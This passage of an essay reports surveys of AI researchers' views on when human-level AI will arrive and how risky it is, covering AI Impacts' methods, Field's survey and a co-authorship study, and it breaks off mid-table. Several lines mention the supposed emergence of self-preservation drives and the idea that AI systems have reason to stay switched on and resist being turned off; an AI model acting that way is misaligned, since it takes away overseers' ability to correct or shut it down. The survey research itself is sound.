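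Other critics answered the warnings without alleging hidden motives. Bender told Prospect that reporters treat people inside the industry as the experts and put everyone else in a "sceptics box". Sara Hooker, who used to work at Google and co-founded the AI company Adaption, said in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that the danger lacked evidence. She recalled that Altman had thought GPT-2, a 2019 model that now seems primitive, too dangerous to release. That false alarm is a reason to trust Altman's judgement less, but it is weak evidence about what much stronger systems could do, and the attack on Hugging Face is at least some evidence of danger. Hooker's other objection, that a few large companies are proposing to decide how fast everybody else may go, is harder to answer.

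Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, was more sympathetic. She says in *AI Potential Danger Provokes Calls for Development Slow Down, Regulation*, from Between The Lines, that her organisation concentrates on the AI already in people's lives and hasn't focused on self-improving AI. But she thinks haste causes trouble with both, and she hopes the leading developers will step back.

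Governments can act on the warnings without deciding whether Amodei or Altman is sincere. Common Dreams quotes a critic named Branch, who says of an open letter from AI companies that a threat serious enough for urgent government action is serious enough for "binding rules, independent oversight, and accountability". Companies that mean what they say should accept such rules, and the rules would help with the harms Gebru describes even if the companies are exaggerating.

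## How far AI researchers disagree about dates

Newspapers report the arguments of a few dozen people, including Amodei, Gebru and Marcus, partly because their views are strong. Most AI researchers don't publicize their views in this way, but since 2012 several teams have surveyed them about when AI will match human abilities. The researchers' answers differ by decades. Some of that difference is real disagreement, but some comes from the wording, because similar researchers give very different dates when the question changes slightly.

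### The first polls

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of people to name the years by which high-level machine intelligence would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. They defined the term less strictly than AI Impacts later did, as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), by Toby Walsh.

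Walsh thought the sample might lean towards early dates. Only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most-cited authors in AI, and researchers who specialise in AGI were the keenest to take part. Those 29 gave a median of 2050 for a 50% chance, so the lean was probably modest.

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, distrusted these results. In 2016 he polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whom the association recognizes as distinguished researchers. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty of the 193 fellows replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to twenty-five years, 67.5% chose more than twenty-five years and 25% chose never. MIT Technology Review published his article as "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

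Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about danger from a question about dates. Russell made much the same point in 2025 in reply to Trump's advisers.

The two polls also conflict less than they seem to. Müller and Bostrom's respondents expected superintelligence to follow HLMI within thirty years. Someone who expected HLMI in 2040 and superintelligence in 2050 would have picked Etzioni's "more than 25 years", which in 2016 meant any time after 2041. Walsh, too, found the polls hard to compare. Etzioni's poll gives little information about how widely opinions varied, because a fellow who meant 2045 and one who meant 2500 would have ticked the same box.

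### The same questions in four surveys

AI Impacts has asked almost the same questions in four surveys, which makes them the best evidence on how opinion has changed. Katja Grace leads the surveys. For the first, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), she and her colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), another team's 2019 follow-up reworded many questions, so it doesn't belong in the series.

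| Date of survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved in six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in about fourteen months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2023 survey invited authors from six publications and conferences instead of two. That change doesn't explain the earlier date, because authors from the original two conferences gave very similar answers to everyone else.

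Opinion about particular abilities changed much less. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved earlier by one year on average, though 11 moved later. Researchers had expected most of these tasks within about ten years, so the dates had less room to move earlier than HLMI's. But when Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks with the 2016 answers, 15 had moved later. Researchers seem to have changed their minds about AI in general more than about specific near-term tasks.

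The fourth survey, from December 2024, came out in September 2026, when its answers were more than eighteen months old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that the survey team invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake. The survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

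At least 79% of the people invited to each survey didn't take part, so the results could be misleading if people who expected early or late dates were keener to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace says that she and her colleagues pay respondents and keep the invitation vague. In 2023 they described the topic as "the future of AI progress". They also checked who had replied, and found that people who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond. In a 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues found that this group expected HLMI eleven years earlier than everyone else. A balanced sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

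Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive, so enthusiasts probably didn't dominate the survey. But most respondents were therefore giving dates for something they hadn't studied closely.

The typical respondent expects a gap between HLMI and superintelligence. In 2023 the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. In *AI 2027* a comparable jump takes months. But when Grace and colleagues described the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI research makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. The two answers don't fit together very well, which is some evidence that respondents hadn't formed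 a consistent view of the future before answering.

### How thousands of answers become one year

AI Impacts calculates its headline date by asking each respondent for three points on a curve rather than a single year. Half of the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take to reach each one. The others see three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and give a probability for each.

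The team then fits a curve to each person's three points. It uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, which can rise quickly at first and have a long tail of late dates. Finally it averages the curves:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to AI reaching the milestone by year t, and F(t) is the average of these probabilities across all N people. The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

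This date can be one that nobody expects. In a hypothetical survey of 100 researchers, fifty think HLMI is 10% likely by 2025, 50% likely by 2030 and 90% likely by 2035. The other fifty give 2085, 2100 and 2115 for the same probabilities. For simplicity, the table uses a bell-shaped curve for each group instead of a gamma distribution.

| Year | Early group's probability of HLMI by then | Late group's probability | Average |
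|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 2035 | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| 2040 | 99.5% | 0% | 49.7% |
| 2048 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 2065 | 100% | 0.1% | 50.1% |
| 2085 | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 2100 | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The average forecast reaches a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in about 2048, yet both groups put the chance that it will arrive between 2040 and 2065 below 1%. A newspaper report that "experts expect human-level AI by 2048" would describe a belief that none of the 100 experts holds.

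The date would also be very unstable. If 51 of the 100 were in the early group, the average would reach 50% in 2038. If two of them moved to the late group, it would not reach 50% until 2076, because the average curve is almost flat between the groups.

Using the median probability for each year would give a date that somebody believes, but that date would jump even further when a few people changed groups. It would be 2030 with 51 of the 100 people in the early group and 2100 with 49, so no single year can summarize their views.

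Averaging the years themselves would be worse still. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and found that the median answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 70 years, but the mean was 784,000 years because some people had typed in enormous numbers.

He also tested the choice of curve. A gamma curve often can't pass through all three of a person's points, and he found that AI Impacts' procedure fitted more than 15% of the answers extremely badly. For one person who thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely. But replacing the gammas with curves that matched every point barely changed the average, so the poor fits matter more for studying individual answers than for the headline result.

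The method of combining the curves matters much more. Adamczewski preferred to pool the HLMI and FAOL answers and take the median, which gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He had very little confidence that the median was better than the mean, and chose it mainly for convenience. The same survey can support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116, depending on which question the analyst uses and how they combine the answers.

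### Wide spread, but one peak or two?

Individual answers from 2023 varied much more than a single date can show. In the table, 15% of respondents gave an answer below the "low" figure, and 15% gave one above the "high" figure.

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until HLMI is 50% likely | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until FAOL is 50% likely | 20 | 70 | 200 |
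| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance of FAOL within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |

Even without the most extreme 30% of answers, researchers' estimates of the year in which HLMI becomes 50% likely ranged from 2030 to 2073. The published graphs can make this spread look smaller, because the band around the average forecast shows only how precisely AI Impacts has measured the average. When Adamczewski plotted a band that contained 95% of individual curves, it covered almost the whole graph.

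Some of this spread comes from how the question was asked, not from disagreement between people. In the table, respondents asked to supply years typically thought HLMI was 50% likely within 20 years, while those asked to supply probabilities typically gave it a 30% chance in the same period. AI Impacts assigned respondents to the two versions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views on average. After AI Impacts fitted curves to the answers and averaged them, one version put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away and the other put it 34 years away. Adamczewski accepts that a purist might call expert opinion unstable instead of divided, since the same researcher could presumably have given either answer.

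Adamczewski also plotted the probabilities respondents gave for particular years to see whether they formed two peaks. For HLMI, he found no year with two strong peaks. For FAOL, he found one large cluster of respondents who put the probability by 2080 and by 2100 near zero, and another who put it near 100%. He called opinion "extremely polarised".

The FAOL answers show the clearest two peaks in these surveys. They show that many researchers disagree confidently about whether machines will be able to do every job by 2100, but not that researchers gather around two dates. Confident people who disagree will produce two peaks in the answers for any year near the middle of their range, even if their dates are spread evenly. Suppose 100 people's central dates are spread evenly from 2030 to 2150, and each person is sure of their own date to within five years. Asked about 2090, nearly half will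 answer close to 0% and nearly half close to 100%.

For the earlier years, 2040 and 2060, most respondents gave full automation of labor (FAOL) a very low probability, while a minority gave it a high one. Under the 1996 kurtosis measure, this split would have wrongly counted as consensus. It roughly matches the public argument, in which a fairly small group expects AI to do everything soon.

It is harder to tell whether researchers have moved further apart or closer together on dates since 2016. In that year's survey, the average forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. In the 2023 survey, those periods were 4 and 24 years. The gap between the two points shrank from 36 years to 20, but both points had moved closer, and the 50% point was six times as far away as the 10% point, compared with five times in 2016. These figures also mix disagreement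 between researchers with each researcher's own uncertainty, so they don't clearly show a change in either direction.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 AI researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", while 46% said a moderate amount and 44% said not much. Differences between groups were modest compared with those within them. The forecasts of respondents educated in Asia and those of the rest differed by eleven years, about a quarter of the range from 2030 to 2073.

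### Why every job comes decades after every task

In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) by 2047. For machines being able to do every occupation (full automation of labor, or FAOL), the 50% date was 2116. This is strange, because a job is largely a collection of tasks, and it is hard to think of a job that machines couldn't do if they had reached HLMI. The FAOL date was at least 56 years after the HLMI date in every survey, and 104 years after it in 2022.

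Grace and colleagues don't know why answers to the two questions differ. To the extent that the questions describe the same event, the researchers call the difference a framing effect, meaning that the wording changed the answers. In the 2024 preprint, they also suggest several ways respondents may have understood the questions differently.

The order of the questions may be one reason respondents gave later dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) than for the automation of all tasks. Before giving a date for FAOL, they estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common answers, 91 in all, were jobs in computing and mathematics. People who have just pictured the hardest job to automate, which may be their own, could easily give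 a later date for all jobs than people who have only read the word "task".

Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Or they may have estimated when companies would *use* machines for every job, although both questions told them to think about feasibility. In that case, a researcher who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow would give a late date for FAOL without doubting the technology.

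Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This difference probably explains little of the 69-year gap, because researchers would have to think such a disruption quite likely for it to add that many years.

Some evidence supports giving the HLMI date more weight. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how far their own area of AI had progressed towards human level since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would get there in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL, though it covers each area separately rather than all of them together. Grace and colleagues also collected judgement-based forecasts from forecasters and AI safety experts, which mostly fell between 2031 and 2060. These forecasters may have read each other's work, so their agreement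 isn't independent confirmation.

The earlier date is also the one people repeat. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, and seven gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both, so readers of these articles would have little idea that the survey also gave a date 69 years later.

### Panels and definitions since 2025

In 2025 an AAAI panel asked whether scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. This is closer to agreement than any result in the surveys about dates, and it supports LeCun's and Marcus's doubts about current methods.

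The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts who forecast nearer and more concrete developments. Portfolio reports that the experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. Researchers can check that forecast within a few years, but it doesn't show when the experts expect human-level AI.

Some of the panel's questions need careful reading. In one round, the average expert predicted that by 2030, 23% of panellists would say AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute first presented this as the probability of the scenario itself, then corrected the wording after a reader objected. The two figures can be very different, because someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" is also certain that most of the panel won't.

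Portfolio also reports that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. The executives may have better information, since they see models before anyone else, or they may be optimistic about their own products. Surveys of published researchers mostly leave out these executives.

A small online poll by the news site Cybernews shows how much answers depend on the definition of AGI. In October 2026 it surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, including papers without peer review. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. That is much easier to achieve than doing "every task better and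 more cheaply", so someone could truthfully say that a 2026 chatbot meets Cybernews's definition and that HLMI is twenty years away.

The survey had 103 respondents, so the 22.3% figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. People with strong opinions may also have been the most likely to answer. Nearly 6% said that even superintelligence already exists, so some respondents may have used the terms very loosely.

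The poll is a useful check on the AAAI result because it shows that some respondents doubted present methods without expecting a long wait for AGI. In the poll, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said it already exists or will within five years. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 19 of the 103 respondents must have given both answers.

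## How far AI researchers disagree about risk

AI researchers disagree at least as widely about the danger as they do about the dates. In October 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The median answer was 5%, the figure most newspapers reported.

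### A median of 5% and a mean of 16%

AI Impacts wrote three versions of the question and gave each respondent one of them at random.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| People's inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

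The second median is higher than the first mostly because people round their answers. Logically it shouldn't be higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. But people tend to answer 5% or 10% and seldom 7%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half the group answers 10% or more. The shares who did so were nearly the same, at 47% for the first question and 51% for the second.

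*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 16.2% to the first version, more than three times the median. Since half the respondents gave 5% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 27%.

A gap like this between the mean and the median shows that some researchers gave high numbers, but not that researchers split into two camps. If 85 out of 100 researchers said 5% and the other 15 said 80%, the median would be 5% and the mean just over 16%, much as in the survey. But only 15% of that group would have given 10% or more, compared with 47% of the survey's respondents. Given that 47% and the survey's mean of 16.2%, at most about one in six respondents can have said 80% or higher. Many must therefore have been moderately worried, so on this question the survey doesn't show the empty middle that DiMaggio and colleagues looked for.

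### Hope and fear in the same person

Every respondent also answered a broader question. Assuming that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, they divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Grace and colleagues found that 68% of the researchers they surveyed thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. So about a third of all respondents expected AI to turn out well but also saw at least a 5% chance of something like extinction. Among pessimists, 59% gave the extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. Zuckerberg and Kokotajlo could each accurately quote many of these researchers in support of their views.

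Some researchers in the survey gave substantial probability to both very good and very bad outcomes, so they don't clearly belong to either an optimistic or a pessimistic camp. This is the survey's best evidence against a clean split between the two.

The broader question also produced lower estimates, with a mean of 9% for "extremely bad", against 16.2% when AI Impacts asked directly about extinction or disempowerment. If anything, the mean for the broader question should have been higher, because respondents had to assume that very powerful AI would exist. The most likely reason it was lower is that respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, and people tend to give a possibility less weight when they can see the alternatives. A change of format nearly halved the average, which is a good reason not to treat any of these figures as precise.

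Researchers came closer to agreeing about what to do. In 2023, 70% said society should give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. When AI Impacts asked what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower (including 5% who chose "much slower"), 27% the current speed and 39% faster (including 16% who chose "much faster"). About 80% therefore chose either the current speed or somewhat slower or faster.

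### Has worry grown?

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their date for HLMI thirteen years earlier, but the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the median has been 5% in every survey since 2016. These results are evidence against the idea that shorter timelines make researchers expect disaster.

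Hope has declined more clearly. In 2016 the median researcher gave the extremely good outcome a 20% chance, and by 2022 that had halved.

In the fourth survey, from December 2024, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 10% and the mean was 18%, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. The median had doubled since 2023, but the mean had risen by less than two percentage points. A small shift in answers was enough to double the median because 47% of respondents had already given 10% or more in 2023. The surveys are also slightly less comparable because the share of invited researchers who took part fell from 15% to about a tenth, with the new figure based on 1,489 answers.

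Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less, half answered between 1% and 25%, and a quarter answered 25% or more. Together with the mean, these figures imply that the most worried quarter averaged between 36% and 61%.

Many AI researchers want more safety research, so Hanania goes too far when he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. But he is right that researchers disagree about how likely the risk is. A 1% risk and a 25% risk could lead a government to opposite decisions about whether a pause is worth its drawbacks.

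Opinion may have shifted again since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Only 35% preferred slower progress in 2023, but the results aren't quite comparable because respondents then were asked which speed would make them optimistic, not what they would support.

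### Two world views, or ten safety researchers?

Severin Field's survey is the main source for the claim that experts divide into two groups, one that sees AI as a "controllable tool" and another that sees it as an "uncontrollable agent". As the first section explained, the correlations behind that claim can't show whether people form separate groups. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and 111 took part.

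His own percentages suggest a lot of overlap between the two views. 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, which he classes as a "tool" view, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which he classes as an "agent" view. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both statements. The two statements are consistent, since a person can think the newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want specialists to work on it.

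Most of the difference between professions comes from the ten or so safety researchers. In the table, 1 means strong disagreement and 5 means strong agreement.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
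| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers to all four questions. AI Impacts found the same in its much larger sample, where both groups' median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%.

Field also tested how well the researchers knew the vocabulary of AI safety, but his paper's abstract understates their knowledge. It says that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the name for Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on, but in the body of the paper 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. A table there shows that 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so 37% knew at least a little about it.

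The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety terms such as instrumental convergence, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that risks are overstated was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

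The ten safety researchers could account for much of the pattern by themselves, since they know the terms from their work. Field reports that 15% of people familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) thought we could always turn AIs off, against 41% of everyone else. But only about 25 people knew the term, so 15% is four people. If all ten safety researchers were among those 25 and none of them agreed, then four of the other 15 did, or 27%. That is only two fewer than the six we would expect if those 15 were as likely to agree as people unfamiliar with the term.

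An experiment in Field's study addresses this more directly. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned passages. One passage was Stuart Russell's short account of why a machine might do exactly what people ask and not what they want. Another was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing, but none of the passages clearly changed anyone's views. Field takes this as a sign that the world views are robust. The result would also make sense if ignorance of the arguments weren't the main cause of low concern. But the experiment is weak evidence for either conclusion. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage, which is too few to detect a moderate change, and reading one short passage doesn't give someone a good knowledge of the field.

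### What researchers say when nobody mentions extinction

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers the open-ended question "What worries you most about AI?" Ananya Karanam read and sorted 3,718 of the replies. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, she reports that only 3.4% named existential risk.

| Worry | Share of replies |
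|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI, such as superintelligence | 2.0% |
| Loss of human agency or meaning | 1.0% |

The last four rows overlap with what AI Impacts means by extinction or disempowerment. Some replies fell into more than one category, so together these rows cover at most about 10% of researchers. The categories are also fuzzy. For example, Karanam filed a comment about AI "in the wrong hands" under misuse, which she defines as incorrect or inappropriate use, though the respondent may well have meant use by criminals.

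Karanam calls the result a corrective to media hype about extinction. The result is fair evidence against the idea that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. But it doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about deepfakes, which already exist.

People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, while a list also reminds them of concerns they wouldn't have thought to write down. In the UCL survey, only 8.8% of respondents raised misinformation unprompted, but 77% counted it among their concerns when they answered a closed question, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. So the 3.4% for existential risk can't show that AI researchers dismiss extinction, just as the 8.8% can't show that they don't care about misinformation.

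In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. One was a powerful AI system whose goals are "not set right", causing a catastrophe. Each scenario drew substantial or extreme concern from more than 30% of researchers, but this one ranked only seventh by the share who chose "extreme". Misinformation came first, with 86% substantially or extremely concerned. The two surveys therefore agree reasonably well about the order of researchers' worries, though they differ in how many worries each person could express.

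The AI researchers surveyed by UCL were also fairly optimistic. Of the 4,260 who took part, 54% said AI has more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% said it has more risks than benefits. Even so, 40% said companies shouldn't develop AI as fast as possible, while 29% said they should.

About half of the AI researchers surveyed (51%) thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, and they were more likely than the rest to see AI as beneficial and to favour fast development. In Field's sample, by contrast, the safety researchers were the most confident that existing methods could produce AGI and also the most worried. So belief in AGI goes with worry among people who work on AI safety, but with enthusiasm in the field at large.

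### The argument over wording and response

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected that some told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, and said that almost any result could then support an alarming conclusion.

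Dietterich is right that the broader question makes that assumption, but the three extinction questions don't. Those questions produced the higher estimates, so the assumption can't be what made the results alarming. His wider complaint is more persuasive. Asking only about extinction encourages people to take it seriously, and he doubts that many respondents analyzed the risk carefully before giving an estimate.

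Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complains that it never specifies how AI would cause extinction. The second version of the question did name loss of control as the mechanism, and the answers barely changed. But it gave no details, and respondents who can't picture how this would happen may be reporting a general feeling about AI.

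AI Impacts acknowledges in its FAQ that the survey questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, so nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to everyone dying. Grace writes there that some respondents mentioned other catastrophes in their comments, and that the share for literal extinction may be low. The survey therefore doesn't support headlines that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

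Some critics suspect that people write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely". An experiment on college graduates partly supports them. When the question included examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, the graduates' estimates of the risk from AI were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that AI researchers could have entered 0% or 1% and that many chose 10% or more. She adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a higher median, 9%. But people who fear AI think about it more, so the higher median doesn't show that thinking about AI raises the estimate.

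The other half of the dispute is about who replied. Critics note that AI Impacts has received money from funders connected with effective altruism, and some suspect that worried researchers were keener to take part. Apart from pointing to the vague invitation, Grace has three answers:

- Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the questions on extinction.
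- Only 10.3% said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs.
- Respondents who had given those effects little or no thought had the same median, 5%.

The last of these is the strongest, because people who have hardly thought about a subject are unlikely to fill in a survey to promote their view of it. It doesn't settle the matter, since about 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted never took part. On the broader question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done so, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%. A gap of nine or ten points between people who answer surveys and people who ignore them is plausible. But the concern isn't limited to a few eccentrics, since about 9% of the researchers contacted would hold it even if no non-respondent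 did.

UCL's result is more vulnerable to the same problem. AI Impacts puts UCL's response rate at 4% and says the UCL team discarded about a fifth of the completed surveys. Grace is comparing a rival's work with her own, but a low response rate is still a weakness.

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, objects that AI Impacts doesn't invite authors from the main AI ethics conferences, who are most likely to think present harms should come first. Grace's evidence doesn't address this objection. The survey may describe machine-learning researchers fairly well and still underrepresent one side of the public argument.

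### How researchers see one another

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55% of the researchers asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. But 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Unless the groups that answered the two questions were very different, some researchers must attribute other people's worry to misunderstanding while being somewhat worried themselves. They may have been thinking of the public's concerns, or of fears based on films about killer robots.

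AI researchers may also misjudge what their colleagues believe. The NLP Community Metasurvey (2022) asked researchers who work on language for their own opinions and how many of their colleagues they thought would agree. They greatly overestimated how many believed that making existing systems bigger would solve almost any important problem in their field. That mistake was about methods, not danger, but a researcher who makes it will probably also overestimate how many people believe AGI is imminent.

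In the Metasurvey, 36% of the 327 respondents agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a disaster this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and the other 64% disagreed. Respondents could not answer "unlikely but possible", so people who gave opposite answers might have given quite similar probabilities. Only about 5% of the researchers the survey was meant to cover responded.

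People who work on AI safety give much higher figures. In February 2026, a group of 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in the field, all due to attend the same summit, gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 2023 median was 5% on the most similar AI Impacts question, which covered the next 100 years. The summit group's median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

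Some of that gap reflects events in the two years between the surveys, but much of it is probably selection, since people who don't expect a disaster seldom make a career of preventing it. Interest in the subject may be enough to produce a high figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5% before the event began, higher than the mean among the safety leaders. The comparison is rough because the Harvard audience chose from broad ranges and answered a slightly different question.

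In the surveys, opinion follows group membership most clearly in the division between safety specialists and other AI researchers. The specialists are too few to move the average in a survey of thousands. They also disagree with one another, and half of them put the chance of catastrophe at 25% or less.

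## How separate the research communities are, measured by co-authorship

AI safety specialists give higher estimates of risk than other AI researchers, but surveys don't show whether the two groups work together. Bibliometric studies, which analyze publication records, can help answer that. Researchers can draw a network in which each author is a point and a line (a "tie") joins any two who have written a paper together. If the field consists of communities that rarely mix, the network will have dense clusters with few ties between them.

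The main study of this kind, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), compares safety with ethics. It started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and the other three specialise in ethics or in secure and trustworthy AI.

### Sorting papers and people

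Roytburg and Miller first searched for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "racial bias". The search found 11,831 papers, many of them irrelevant. In a test on papers they had labelled by hand, 41% of the papers that weren't about safety matched a safety keyword, and 56% of those that weren't about ethics matched an ethics keyword. They therefore used a language model to classify papers by title and abstract, keeping only those whose main topic was safety or ethics, which left 6,442. On a sample of 120 papers, the model's labels matched those of each of two human judges more than 90% of the time.

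They then gave every paper a score:

score = safety keywords / (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. Roytburg and Miller call a paper "pure safety" if it scores 1, "pure ethics" if it scores 0, and "mixed" if it scores in between. They scored authors the same way, by combining their papers, and left anyone with only one paper out of the author network.

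| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
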